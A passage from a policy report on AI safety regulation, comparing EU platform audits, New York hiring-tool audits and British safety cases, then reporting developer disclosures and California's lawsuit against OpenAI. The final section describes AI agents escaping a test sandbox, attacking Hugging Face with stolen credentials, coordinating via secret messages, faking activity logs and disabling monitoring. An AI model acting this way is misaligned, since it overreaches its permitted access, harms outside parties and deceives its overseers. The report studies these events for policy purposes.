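The Commission has used an audit finding in enforcement at least once. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its misleading "verified" badges, its poor archive of advertisements and its restrictions on researchers. The Commission did not publish its reasoning, but a US House committee released the document containing it the following month.

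The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) cites FTI's audit against X's defence of its advertising archive. FTI had called the search results "overly challenging for the average user" and had failed to get X's automated access route to work. X could not withdraw these findings by dropping FTI. But the Commission relied more on other evidence than on the audit. Its own tests showed that X made users wait 200 seconds for reports it could deliver in 15, and French research found roughly half of a sample of advertisements missing from the archive. The decision left X's risk assessment to a separate investigation.

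X also objected that the European Commission had used X's own risk assessment against it. X had acknowledged risks from the "verified" badge in that assessment, and it argued that punishing companies for such admissions gives them a bad incentive. The Commission replied that ignoring the assessments would encourage platforms to treat them as a formality. X has a point, since lawyers who read this decision may well advise clients to admit less. But the objection is weaker if a company can also be punished for admitting too little.

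That happened in May 2026, when the European Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for a poor risk assessment. According to *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service, and had seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products. The Commission paid an independent laboratory to buy goods on Temu and test them. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained excessive levels of chemicals or had parts that a child could choke on.

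The Commission's published list of its evidence includes Temu's assessments and answers to questions, the test purchases, and customs data. The list does not include an audit, although it is not exhaustive. Temu had not published an audit by December 2025.

In July the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million, the largest DSA penalty so far, for failing both to assess and to reduce the risk of illegal goods. KPMG had declined to give an opinion on these duties, among others, in the first round. AliExpress had measured the success of its moderation with a single indicator that did not capture whether illegal products appeared or came back, according to The Brussels Times' *EU fines AliExpress €550m as moderation failures leave users at risk*. Jahangir (2026) reports in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* that the company called the fine disproportionate and its risk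 management sound.

Officials do read the assessments. By January 2026 the Commission had sent platforms 58 formal requests for information, most often about Articles 34 and 35, and 15 of them had led to investigations. In 2026 it issued preliminary findings that Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 was "incomplete and arbitrary" because Meta had not adequately considered outside evidence of how many of them used Facebook and Instagram. Sarah K (2026), writing for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, takes such cases as a sign that platforms can no longer rely on opaque internal judgements.

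The Temu case also shows that an outsider can check a risk judgement itself, not only the procedure behind it. The Commission tested the conclusion by buying chargers. Testing whether a model could help somebody cause a rare catastrophe is much harder, but an official who doubted the 3% success rate for M could likewise commission new test runs.

### Do later rounds get better?

A defender of the DSA audits could fairly say that they have had only three years to develop, while company auditing has had more than a century. Even Holznagel, one of their sharpest critics, expects auditors, companies, regulators and courts to disagree at first about what the law requires, then move towards a common view.

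There is some evidence that compulsory audits improve self-assessment. In the first round, auditors commented on half of the platforms' compliance with Article 34, often because the platforms had no formal process for assessing risk. KPMG reports that most had one by the second round. Negative audit opinions on recommendation systems had reached 25% on some duties, then disappeared.

But fewer negative audit opinions need not mean safer platforms. Much of the progress KPMG describes consists of documented procedures, as Michael Power's account of auditing would also predict.

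The third round, published around the start of December 2026, offers better evidence of progress on child protection. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that most companies now compare their practices with the guidelines on protecting children that the Commission issued in July 2025. Snapchat added new risks to its assessment, including the recruitment of children into crime. A standard published by a regulator makes it harder for a company to substitute its own and gives an auditor something to measure the company against.

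Some auditors have also become willing to reject a client's reasoning. Pornhub argued that checking every visitor's age would endanger adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. FTI rejected this argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting children for the second year in a row. AliExpress rated the risk of fraud on its site as "very low", and FTI replied that the company had not shown that its measures against illegal and suspected counterfeit goods were effective enough. The existing rules therefore allow auditors to assess a company's judgement if they are willing to. FTI's clients may be worse than other firms' clients. FTI was probably not just being harsh, because the Commission has since fined two of them, X and AliExpress.

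Pornhub still refuses to introduce the checks after two years of negative audit opinions. Other auditors continued to leave gaps in 2026. Deloitte excluded seven areas from its audit of the fashion marketplace Shein because of open investigations, and KPMG again gave no opinion on how TikTok protects children.

The assessments have also become harder to compare from year to year. Meta merged its Facebook and Instagram assessments into one and cut the page count by 45%. Meta, TikTok, Pornhub and several others changed how they score risks, so a lower score may reflect a new scale. Scott and Jahangir add that the documents do not show whether the companies are keeping users safe.

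### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, handles the auditor's criteria in nearly the opposite way. An employer may use an automated tool to help choose candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

The city's rules prescribe how to calculate the impact ratio. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women to an interview, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. An auditor has little room to adopt an employer's preferred definition of fairness, so the results should be easier to compare than risk ratings from social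 media platforms.

The law sets no minimum score, however. An employer whose tool scores 0.5 has to publish the figure but does not have to fix the tool, stop using it or explain the result, though other laws against discrimination still apply. X, by contrast, had to give written reasons for ignoring FTI.

Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. A company can say that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, and an applicant has no way to check.

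For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents at 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than one employer in twenty had published an audit. The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting a missing audit, since an employer with none on its website might be breaking the law, might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition.

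Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with bad results may have concluded that the law did not apply to them, since a published ratio of 0.6 would help a rejected applicant's lawyer. The researchers consider employers' discretion a possible explanation. If it is the right one, the audits could all be accurate and still give a misleading picture of hiring tools in general.

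The platform law avoids this problem because the Commission names the companies it covers. Frontier developers have less discretion than New York's employers, since the state laws define them by computing power and revenue.

New York's enforcement made matters worse. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can impose fines of up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, but it mostly waited for complaints. Applicants rarely know that software has scored them, so few can complain. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported that the department had received only two complaints. The Comptroller's staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, which failed to direct 75% of them to the department.

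The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases.

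## Does a power of refusal make safety cases work? Oil platforms, aircraft, buildings and hospitals

New York's employers can mostly ignore the audit rule for hiring tools because hardly anyone checks. An oil company in British waters has to take its safety case more seriously because it can't operate a platform until a regulator accepts the case. This power of refusal led operators to fix some dangerous equipment, but nobody has separated its effect on accidents from the effects of other changes in the same period. The people who approve a safety case may also fail to read it properly. This happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, and 14 people later died because of a hazard the case had left unresolved.

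The table compares four British regimes.

| | Offshore oil and gas | Nimrod aircraft, 2001–2005 | High-rise homes in England | Digital tools in the NHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the case | The operator or rig owner | BAE Systems, then a Ministry of Defence team | The building's owner | The manufacturer and the NHS body that uses the tool |
| Who accepts it | A regulator | The same Ministry of Defence team, with an outside adviser | A regulator | The NHS body itself |
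| Without acceptance | Operating is illegal | Nobody withheld it | The owner can resubmit, and residents usually stay | Thousands of tools are in use anyway |
| Record | 89 accepted by March 1995, none at an impasse | Approved with a fatal hazard misjudged | 125 of the first 170 refused | 70% had no documented safety assurance |

### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Government inspectors had visited the platform in June 1987 and again in June 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, called those inspections "superficial to the point of being little use", as the Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported. The inspectors had missed obvious deficiencies, and Cullen blamed this partly on poor guidance and a persistent shortage of staff.

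*Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) quotes the first of Cullen's 106 recommendations, which was that the law should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation. An inspector who samples equipment may find a faulty valve, but is less likely to discover that the operator has never worked out how a fire would spread. A safety case makes the operator do that work and show it to somebody.

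The resulting regulations took effect in May 1993. Operators had to show that they managed safety adequately and would reduce the risk from major accidents to the lowest level "reasonably practicable". This standard lets the operator judge when further safety measures would be unreasonable, so the regulator has to assess judgements as well as measurements. From 30 November 1995 it was illegal to operate an installation without an accepted safety case.

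Assessors at the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), usually discussed a concern informally first, then sent the operator a written "Issue Note" if necessary. A Level 1 note described a problem that the operator had to resolve before acceptance, and a Level 2 note described one that might prevent acceptance. Senior officials made the final decision and sent it to the company and the workforce's representatives. An operator could ask for a review of a refusal.

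### What the assessors' questions changed

The Health and Safety Executive's (HSE) *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) covers the first two years. HSE was judging its own regime, although it hired Aberdeen University researchers to survey managers and workers. By the end of March 1995, HSE had accepted 89 safety cases, and no dispute had reached the review stage.

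HSE did not accept everything without question. Its assessors had sent 13 Level 1 notes and 575 Level 2 notes, and operators had resolved most of them. In a sample of cases, about 45% of the notes concerned engineering, 40% the analysis of hazards and risks, and 15% management.

Only about 10% of the notes in the sample led to tangible safety improvements, such as new equipment or a significant change in management. Another 45% led operators to clarify their arguments, and the other 45% to supply more information. Some of the improvements were substantial. One operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform after assessors raised the possibility that its moorings could fail. Another brought forward fire protection and other upgrades by up to a year. The major changes that HSE lists cost between about £10,000 and £8 million each.

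The owner of one drilling rig had not shown that the risks to workers on board were tolerable and would not commit to upgrading the rig. The owner withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in the UK. A count of refusals would not include this rig, even though the regime kept it out of British waters.

The safety case for M, the invented model from earlier sections, could receive a Level 1 note about its 10% limit. If the developer had a good explanation, the note might lead only to a clarification. Otherwise, it might lead to a stricter limit and added safeguards.

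HSE thought its indirect effect might be as large as its direct one, because operators who expect a thorough assessment have reason to find and fix problems before they submit. This is plausible but hard to measure. One manager said the regulations had forced the company to return to first principles. Of the 21 companies surveyed, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other twelve gave most of the credit to Cullen's report.

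Workers also approved of the requirement for an accepted safety case. Of the 1,102 who returned a questionnaire, 72% said it made them more confident that somebody was managing or reducing the risks. However, almost one in four thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE to the company, and more than one in five thought HSE wrote it. Their confidence is therefore weak evidence that the safety cases were good.

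### Predicted deaths and recorded accidents

HSE also compared the estimated risk at 13 installations before and after the safety work their operators had planned. It multiplied each worker's yearly risk of death by the number of workers to get the expected deaths per year. At one platform that started up in 1978, each worker's yearly risk was due to fall from 3.9 in 1,000 to 0.83 in 1,000. With 155 people on board and another 155 on leave, expected deaths would fall from about 1.2 a year to about 0.26.

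Across all 13 installations, expected deaths fell by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. The installation with the highest individual risk, a small one that workers visited only for maintenance, showed no reduction.

These are forecasts by the operators' own staff and contractors, and some of the planned work had not yet happened. HSE argued that many of the errors in such calculations would cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. That is reasonable for errors that affect both estimates equally, but an operator seeking acceptance has a reason to be optimistic about the "after" figure.

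Injuries, deaths, dangerous incidents and leaks of oil and gas declined somewhat under the new regime, but few researchers have tried to work out how much of the decline it caused. Over the same period, a separate 1989 law made operators fit emergency valves to pipelines, companies redesigned equipment on their own initiative, and automation reduced the number of people exposed to danger. The three old platforms with the largest predicted improvements were undergoing major modifications, partly for commercial reasons. Some companies also acted before the regulations existed because they had read Cullen's recommendations, so comparing accidents before and after 1993 would not isolate the effect of the law.

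Disasters are too rare to settle whether safety cases work. *Offshore Safety Management Systems*, an early critique of the regulations, notes that a few major accidents had pushed up the North Sea's fatality figures, although safety was normally of a high standard. Suppose a disaster as bad as Piper Alpha would happen once in 30 years on average if safety cases made no difference, and once in 90 years if they worked. The chance of 30 years without such a disaster would be about 37% if they made no difference and about 72% if they worked, so three disaster-free decades would not quite double the odds that they worked. Leaks are common enough to give more reliable statistics, but a company could reduce small leaks without becoming much better at preventing an explosion.

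Aberdeen's researchers estimated that the regime had cost the industry about £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, including repairs and upgrades, or around £6 million for each of the 216 existing installations. Some managers complained of paperwork, and drilling companies doubted that rules prompted by a fire on a large production platform suited their rigs. Almost all the oil companies surveyed nevertheless said that the regulations had improved their operations overseas, where British law did not apply.

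### The time it takes to read a safety case

HSE received all 216 cases for existing installations by its deadline of 30 November 1993. Sixteen months later it had finished assessing 92 of them, against a plan of 118. In Hudson's *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators*, an HSE official called the task a huge undertaking. *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996) reports that the industry completed the change to safety cases in November 1995, so the first full round of assessments took about two years.

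Oil companies could keep operating existing platforms during those two years. A frontier developer might replace a model twice in the same period.

HSE had more difficulty with safety cases for installations still at the design stage. It had received 13 by March 1995 and complained that some came too late for its comments to have much effect on the project. It recognised that this was partly because it asked for details that engineers only work out as a project develops. A detailed safety case may therefore arrive after the operator has committed to the design.

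AI developers face the same problem, because by the time M has test results, its developer has spent a great deal of money on it and wants to sell it. A regulator could ask for a short safety case before training, covering the planned safeguards and the limits the developer would apply, and a fuller one before release. The developer would then have to choose its 10% limit before it knew that M had scored 3%.

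### The Nimrod safety case

Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. All 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct.

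The danger came from design decisions made over two decades. Engineers fitted the original duct in about 1969, connected an additional system to it in about 1979 and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. A safety case was the best opportunity to notice the combined effect of these decisions. The Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, when work on the Nimrod's safety case was already under way. That work lasted nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

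The defence company BAE Systems carried out the first two phases. It left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", many of them with only a vague recommendation for further work. One of these was H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire involving the hot-air duct. At meetings in 2004, BAE gave its customer the impression that it had completed the task, and Haddon-Cave found that the company had deliberately not disclosed how much was unfinished.

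The customer was the ministry's Nimrod project team, which had put a relatively junior person in charge of the work. The team approved BAE's reports without reading them carefully, then classified the remaining hazards itself, rating H73 as "tolerable". QinetiQ, another defence company, was supposed to provide independent advice, but it signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230. Investigators who know which hazard caused an accident can easily overestimate how obvious it was beforehand. But even without knowing that hazard H73 would prove fatal, an official with no engineering training could have seen that 40% of the hazards in the safety case were still open and asked why it was incomplete.

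He traced the failure largely to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This was weak evidence, partly because the aircraft had not had the permanent refuelling equipment for all of that time, and because a fire required fuel to escape and reach the duct. In November 2004 the same kind of duct ruptured on another Nimrod, but the people working on the safety case did not reconsider H73 after this warning.

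Developers and reviewers of AI models can make a similar mistake. Months of public use helped persuade METR about Claude Opus 4.6. That use is good evidence about common failures, but less useful evidence about rare failures or about a new version of the model with different tools.

The Ministry of Defence also had a conflict of interest that HSE did not have offshore. It needed the Nimrod to fly, had commissioned the safety case and wrote the final part itself, so the team that could reject the case would have been rejecting some of its own work. The ministry was trying to cut the cost of supporting its equipment by 20% in five years, and Haddon-Cave found that this pressure had distracted it from safety. An AI developer whose own safety committee approves its safety cases is in much the same position, particularly if the committee's members answer to the managers who want to release the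 model.

### Military safety cases after the Nimrod review

Haddon-Cave thought that many of the ministry's other safety cases were poor. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists his complaints, including excessive length, obscure language, too little attention to the major hazards and the routine use of outside consultants to write the documents. He wanted the ministry to write shorter, more relevant documents in-house and to call them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming that the system was safe.

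The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, 18 of them only in principle, according to the Military Aviation Authority (2014). It rejected the new name. The authority was set up in April 2010 in response to his call for an independent body to regulate military aviation. Its current manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on common mistakes in safety cases that uses the Nimrod as an example.

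Haddon-Cave thought the problem extended beyond the armed forces. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, he warned a conference of nuclear engineers in 2017 about "paper safety" and the false sense of security it creates.

### High-rise buildings in England

England's Building Safety Regulator, set up after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, refuses far more safety cases than HSE did offshore. Owners of high-rise residential buildings must submit a safety case when the regulator asks for one, and it issues a certificate if it is satisfied. Inside Housing's *Building Safety Regulator rejects nearly 75% of cases in early figures* reports that the regulator was reviewing cases for 1,454 of the highest-risk buildings. It had completed 170 assessments and refused certificates to 125 buildings.

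Refusals remained common. Cascade Risk's *What the early refusal rates tell us about safety cases* reports a later total of 567 assessments and a refusal rate of 73%, and says more than half of the refused buildings were facing enforcement action. Cascade Risk is a consultancy and may benefit from owners' worries about refusal, but its rate is almost the same as the earlier one.

The contrast with HSE's record does not mean that building inspectors are stricter. HSE's assessors gave operators a chance to resolve every problem before deciding, so an operator could improve a weak case and have it recorded as an acceptance. The building regulator records a refusal first, and the owner can then correct and resubmit the case. Oil companies also employ many engineers, while the owner of an old tower may not have its original drawings. A refusal may therefore mean that the building is dangerous,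 or only that its owner cannot prove it is safe.

A refusal also has less immediate force than it did offshore. Brocade, in a commercial guide to the certificates, says that a refusal does not close the building. Moving hundreds of residents out might harm them more than leaving them there while the owner makes repairs. A regulator would have a similar difficulty with an AI model that hospitals and businesses already relied on. The regulator could refuse a new model more easily, because nobody would yet depend on it.

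The same regulator does have the power to stop new high-rise construction, because developers need its approval, at a stage called Gateway 2, before they can start work. Gateway 2 applications show how a regulator with a power of refusal can delay projects when it cannot keep up, although they are different from the safety cases that owners of occupied buildings submit. Between October 2023 and March 2025, approval took nine months on average, against a legal target of 12 weeks, according to CMS (2026). An official inquiry called the delays unacceptable and said they threatened the government's target of building 1.5 million homes.

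Applicants were responsible for some of the delay. NFRC's *BSR Update* (2026) reports that between February and May 2026 the regulator decided 323 applications and approved 71% of them, but another 298 were invalid or withdrawn. The regulator still had 1,367 live applications. The Smoke Control Association's *Latest data reveals rise in Gateway 2 approvals* reports that the regulator has 176 internal staff and 506 outside specialists, including 135 structural engineers and 111 fire service professionals.

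Reforms have since made the process much faster. CMS says the wait for new projects had fallen to about 13 weeks by February 2026. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) records 368 decisions in the 12 weeks to 28 June and an approval rate of 85% for work to fix existing buildings. The published rates do not show whether a higher approval rate reflects better applications, which the regulator's improved guidance could have led to, or pressure on the regulator to approve more.

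A nine-month wait would be unworkable for some AI safety cases. Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro covered only four months, so it would have expired before the regulator answered. Even a 13-week wait would use up most of that period.

### Digital tools in English hospitals

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has a legal duty to produce safety documents for its software but does not need a regulator to accept them. The duty comes from two standards, which NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes. DCB0129 requires manufacturers to manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 covers the hospitals and other organisations that use the software. A hospital needs its own assessment because safe software can become dangerous if, for example, staff enter drug doses differently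 from how its designers expected.

Nobody routinely monitors or enforces compliance with the standards, according to Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues. In February and March 2025 they used freedom-of-information requests to ask 239 NHS organisations how many digital tools each used and how many met the standards. Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* reports that 204 replied and 178 provided usable data, covering 14,747 uses of such tools. More than 10,000 of these, or 70%, had no documented safety assurance.

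At the median organisation, 25.6% of the tools had full assurance. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* reports that the share across all tools was only 17%, probably because organisations with many tools did worse than those with few. The true shares may be lower still, since organisations that kept no records are less likely to provide data.

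A hospital without the documents cannot show which hazards anyone considered, and anyone reviewing the judgement would have nothing to read. Many of these tools may still pose little risk, and staff may have checked some of them without recording it. The chair of a council of clinical safety officers called the findings alarming but not surprising.

These results support the argument that a legal duty alone is not enough, since the NHS duty is clear and most tools do not meet it. They do not show that every tool should need a regulator's acceptance. Assessing each of the 14,747 uses for two weeks would take one person more than 560 years. Requiring acceptance is more practical for a small number of systems that could each do great harm, such as frontier AI models.

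### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), doubts that safety cases help even when a regulator reads them. She sets out her objections in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that they resemble Haddon-Cave's. Her main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached. Engineers whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for reasons why it is. They will run different tests, and may notice different things, than if their job were to find out how the system could kill somebody.

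M's developer could make this mistake without being dishonest. Its testers need a success rate below 10%, and when they get 3%, they write up the result. If they had got 12%, they would probably have checked the test for mistakes. Anthropic did something similar when it followed up only with the employees whose survey answers implied a higher risk.

Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Railways and carmakers also use safety cases, so his claim applies beyond aircraft and oil platforms.

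Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. They reject some other criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write a safety case at the end of development. This reply is less useful to an AI developer that does write its case at the end, and Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers mostly have that kind of safety case in mind.

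Another reply came from an engineer in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a 2014 exchange on a safety mailing list. He wrote that he saw no systematic bias among assessors who worked with safety cases, and that they approached their work much as civil aerospace assessors did. Some companies submitted the same material for the same equipment under both systems. Leveson (2014) answered a critic in the same exchange, arguing that the critic had invented a narrow definition of confirmation bias and then concluded that the problem was narrow.

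The engineer's experience mainly concerns the people who assess safety cases, while Leveson's objection applies first to the people who write them. A good assessor can correct a writer's bias by asking about evidence the writer did not look for. HSE's assessors did this offshore, where about 40% of the notes in the sample questioned the operator's analysis of hazards and risks. But on the Nimrod, the assessors shared the writers' assumption that the aircraft was safe.

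Both critics and supporters of safety cases can cite the Nimrod aircraft accident. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses it as an example of a "paperwork culture" and says that the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor. The Nimrod review's executive summary calls the ministry's safety case regime ineffective and wasteful, but it also says that a careful safety case would have saved the aircraft, and it recommends better safety cases instead of none.

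### How little anyone has tested

After several decades, the evidence in this dispute is still mostly case histories and professional experience. Habli and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether most safety activities work or are worth the cost. This is a fair defence against critics who hold safety cases to a higher standard than the alternatives, but it gives a legislature little help in deciding whether to require safety cases.

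In one of the broader reviews, funded by NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described 12 uses of assurance cases, a wider category that includes safety cases, and surveyed the methods for evaluating them. Such examples show how engineers in different industries use the technique, but not whether it prevents accidents. Testing that would require comparable projects without assurance cases, because successful projects may have had better engineers or more money.

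Attempts to quantify confidence in a safety case have the same weakness. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of the proposed techniques would give trustworthy results in practice. Their inventors usually presented an example with a plausible result but did not test the technique in a controlled experiment or against past cases. If M's developer told a regulator that it was 95% confident in its safety case, the regulator would have no proven way to check the figure and would have to go back to the argument.

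## What has followed from developers' disclosures

In November 2026 California's Attorney General sued OpenAI, whose AI agents had broken into another company's servers in July. The public learned of the break-in from announcements that SB 53, California's AI safety law, did not require. The state sued under two older laws. Other official action has also mostly followed incidents. Few people with power over a developer seem to have acted because they read its safety argument and found it weak.

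| Case | What the developer disclosed | Who acted | Did the disclosure cause the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Its agents' role, voluntarily | California's Attorney General investigated and sued | Partly; the victim had already announced the break-in |
| California's proposals, November 2026 | Escapes from test environments, also voluntarily | The governor and his expert panel | Largely |
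| Release of GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Its safety framework | A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 | Yes, but no penalty seems to have followed |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Little; the press reported the decision | OpenAI shelved the release | No, its own tests did |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, February 2026 | A rewritten policy without the pledge | No official seems to have acted | There was no action to explain |

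### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models' full hacking ability, with the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks switched off, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was an internal service that fetched software libraries. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then used stolen credentials and other methods to break into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI tools. OpenAI said the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test.

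METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, later investigated. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack. The agents also left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. No law required OpenAI to tell the public, but staying silent would have been risky while Hugging Face was looking for the attacker.

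OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. METR and Redwood also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. The public therefore got a detailed account of what the agents did but learned much less about the decisions of the people running the test. A safety case for that test would have had to explain why OpenAI expected the sandbox to contain the agents.

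### Why SB 53 did not require a report

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES, the state's disaster-response agency. The California Assembly set out the definition in its analysis of the bill. It covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
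- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour

Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". This is easy to confirm for the first three kinds, since nobody has reported any deaths, injuries or damage close to $1 billion.

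The fourth is less clear. The law excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI was testing hacking, so the exclusion does not cover its evaluation, although KQED reported that it expressly does. An agent that fakes its activity logs is arguably deceiving its developer to get around monitoring.

Cal OES could still reasonably conclude that the attack did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The opposite conclusion would also be reasonable, because the models had attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. The developer makes this judgement first. If it decides that an incident does not qualify, SB 53 does not require it to tell the state about the incident or explain its decision.

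Legislators had narrowed the definition late in the bill's passage, limiting some categories to incidents that caused harm. An attack that injured no one would have been more likely to qualify under the earlier text. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exemption to the ban on false statements and made developers' assessments of internal risks confidential.

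California would not have learned of this attack any sooner if OpenAI had been required to report it. A report due fifteen days after OpenAI's announcement would have been due on 5 August, when the attack had already been international news for two weeks. But Reuters did not link OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website until September. If OpenAI knew about that incident at the time, the state could have learned of it months earlier under a broader definition of reportable incidents.

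Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said that SB 1047 would also have let California start setting up mandatory audits. Both had campaigned for the bill. Nobody can know whether an auditor would have found the flaw in the sandbox.

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* dates a subpoena to October. Bonta refers to several subpoenas, so both dates may be right. He sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November.

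The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes. Attorney General Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only days after the attack, when Hugging Face told it what had happened.

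The suit alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers a considerable number of people. Bonta did not bring either claim directly under SB 53 and does not mention that law in his opening allegations. He could still use it in the unfair competition claim, because California courts treat a breach of another statute as an "unlawful" practice.

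The older laws may also suit the state better. SB 53 exempts false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, while under the Unfair Competition Law the state can win by showing that a statement was likely to deceive the public. The state can also base claims on assurances that OpenAI gave before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and it does not have to link them to a catastrophic risk.

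Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations, one for each loss of control that OpenAI has admitted, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total. They could owe much more if the court counted every user whom OpenAI had misled. Bonta also seeks an order for OpenAI to change its practices and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. These remedies probably matter more than the penalties for a company of OpenAI's size.

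### The evidence in the complaint

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and not all of them are confirmed cyberattacks. Judging how common such failures are would also require knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and what it counted as losing control.

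OpenAI gave the figure to an official who had the power to investigate it, but that power had limits. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

Bonta also cites OpenAI's own publications as evidence that its testing is dangerous. In early October the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

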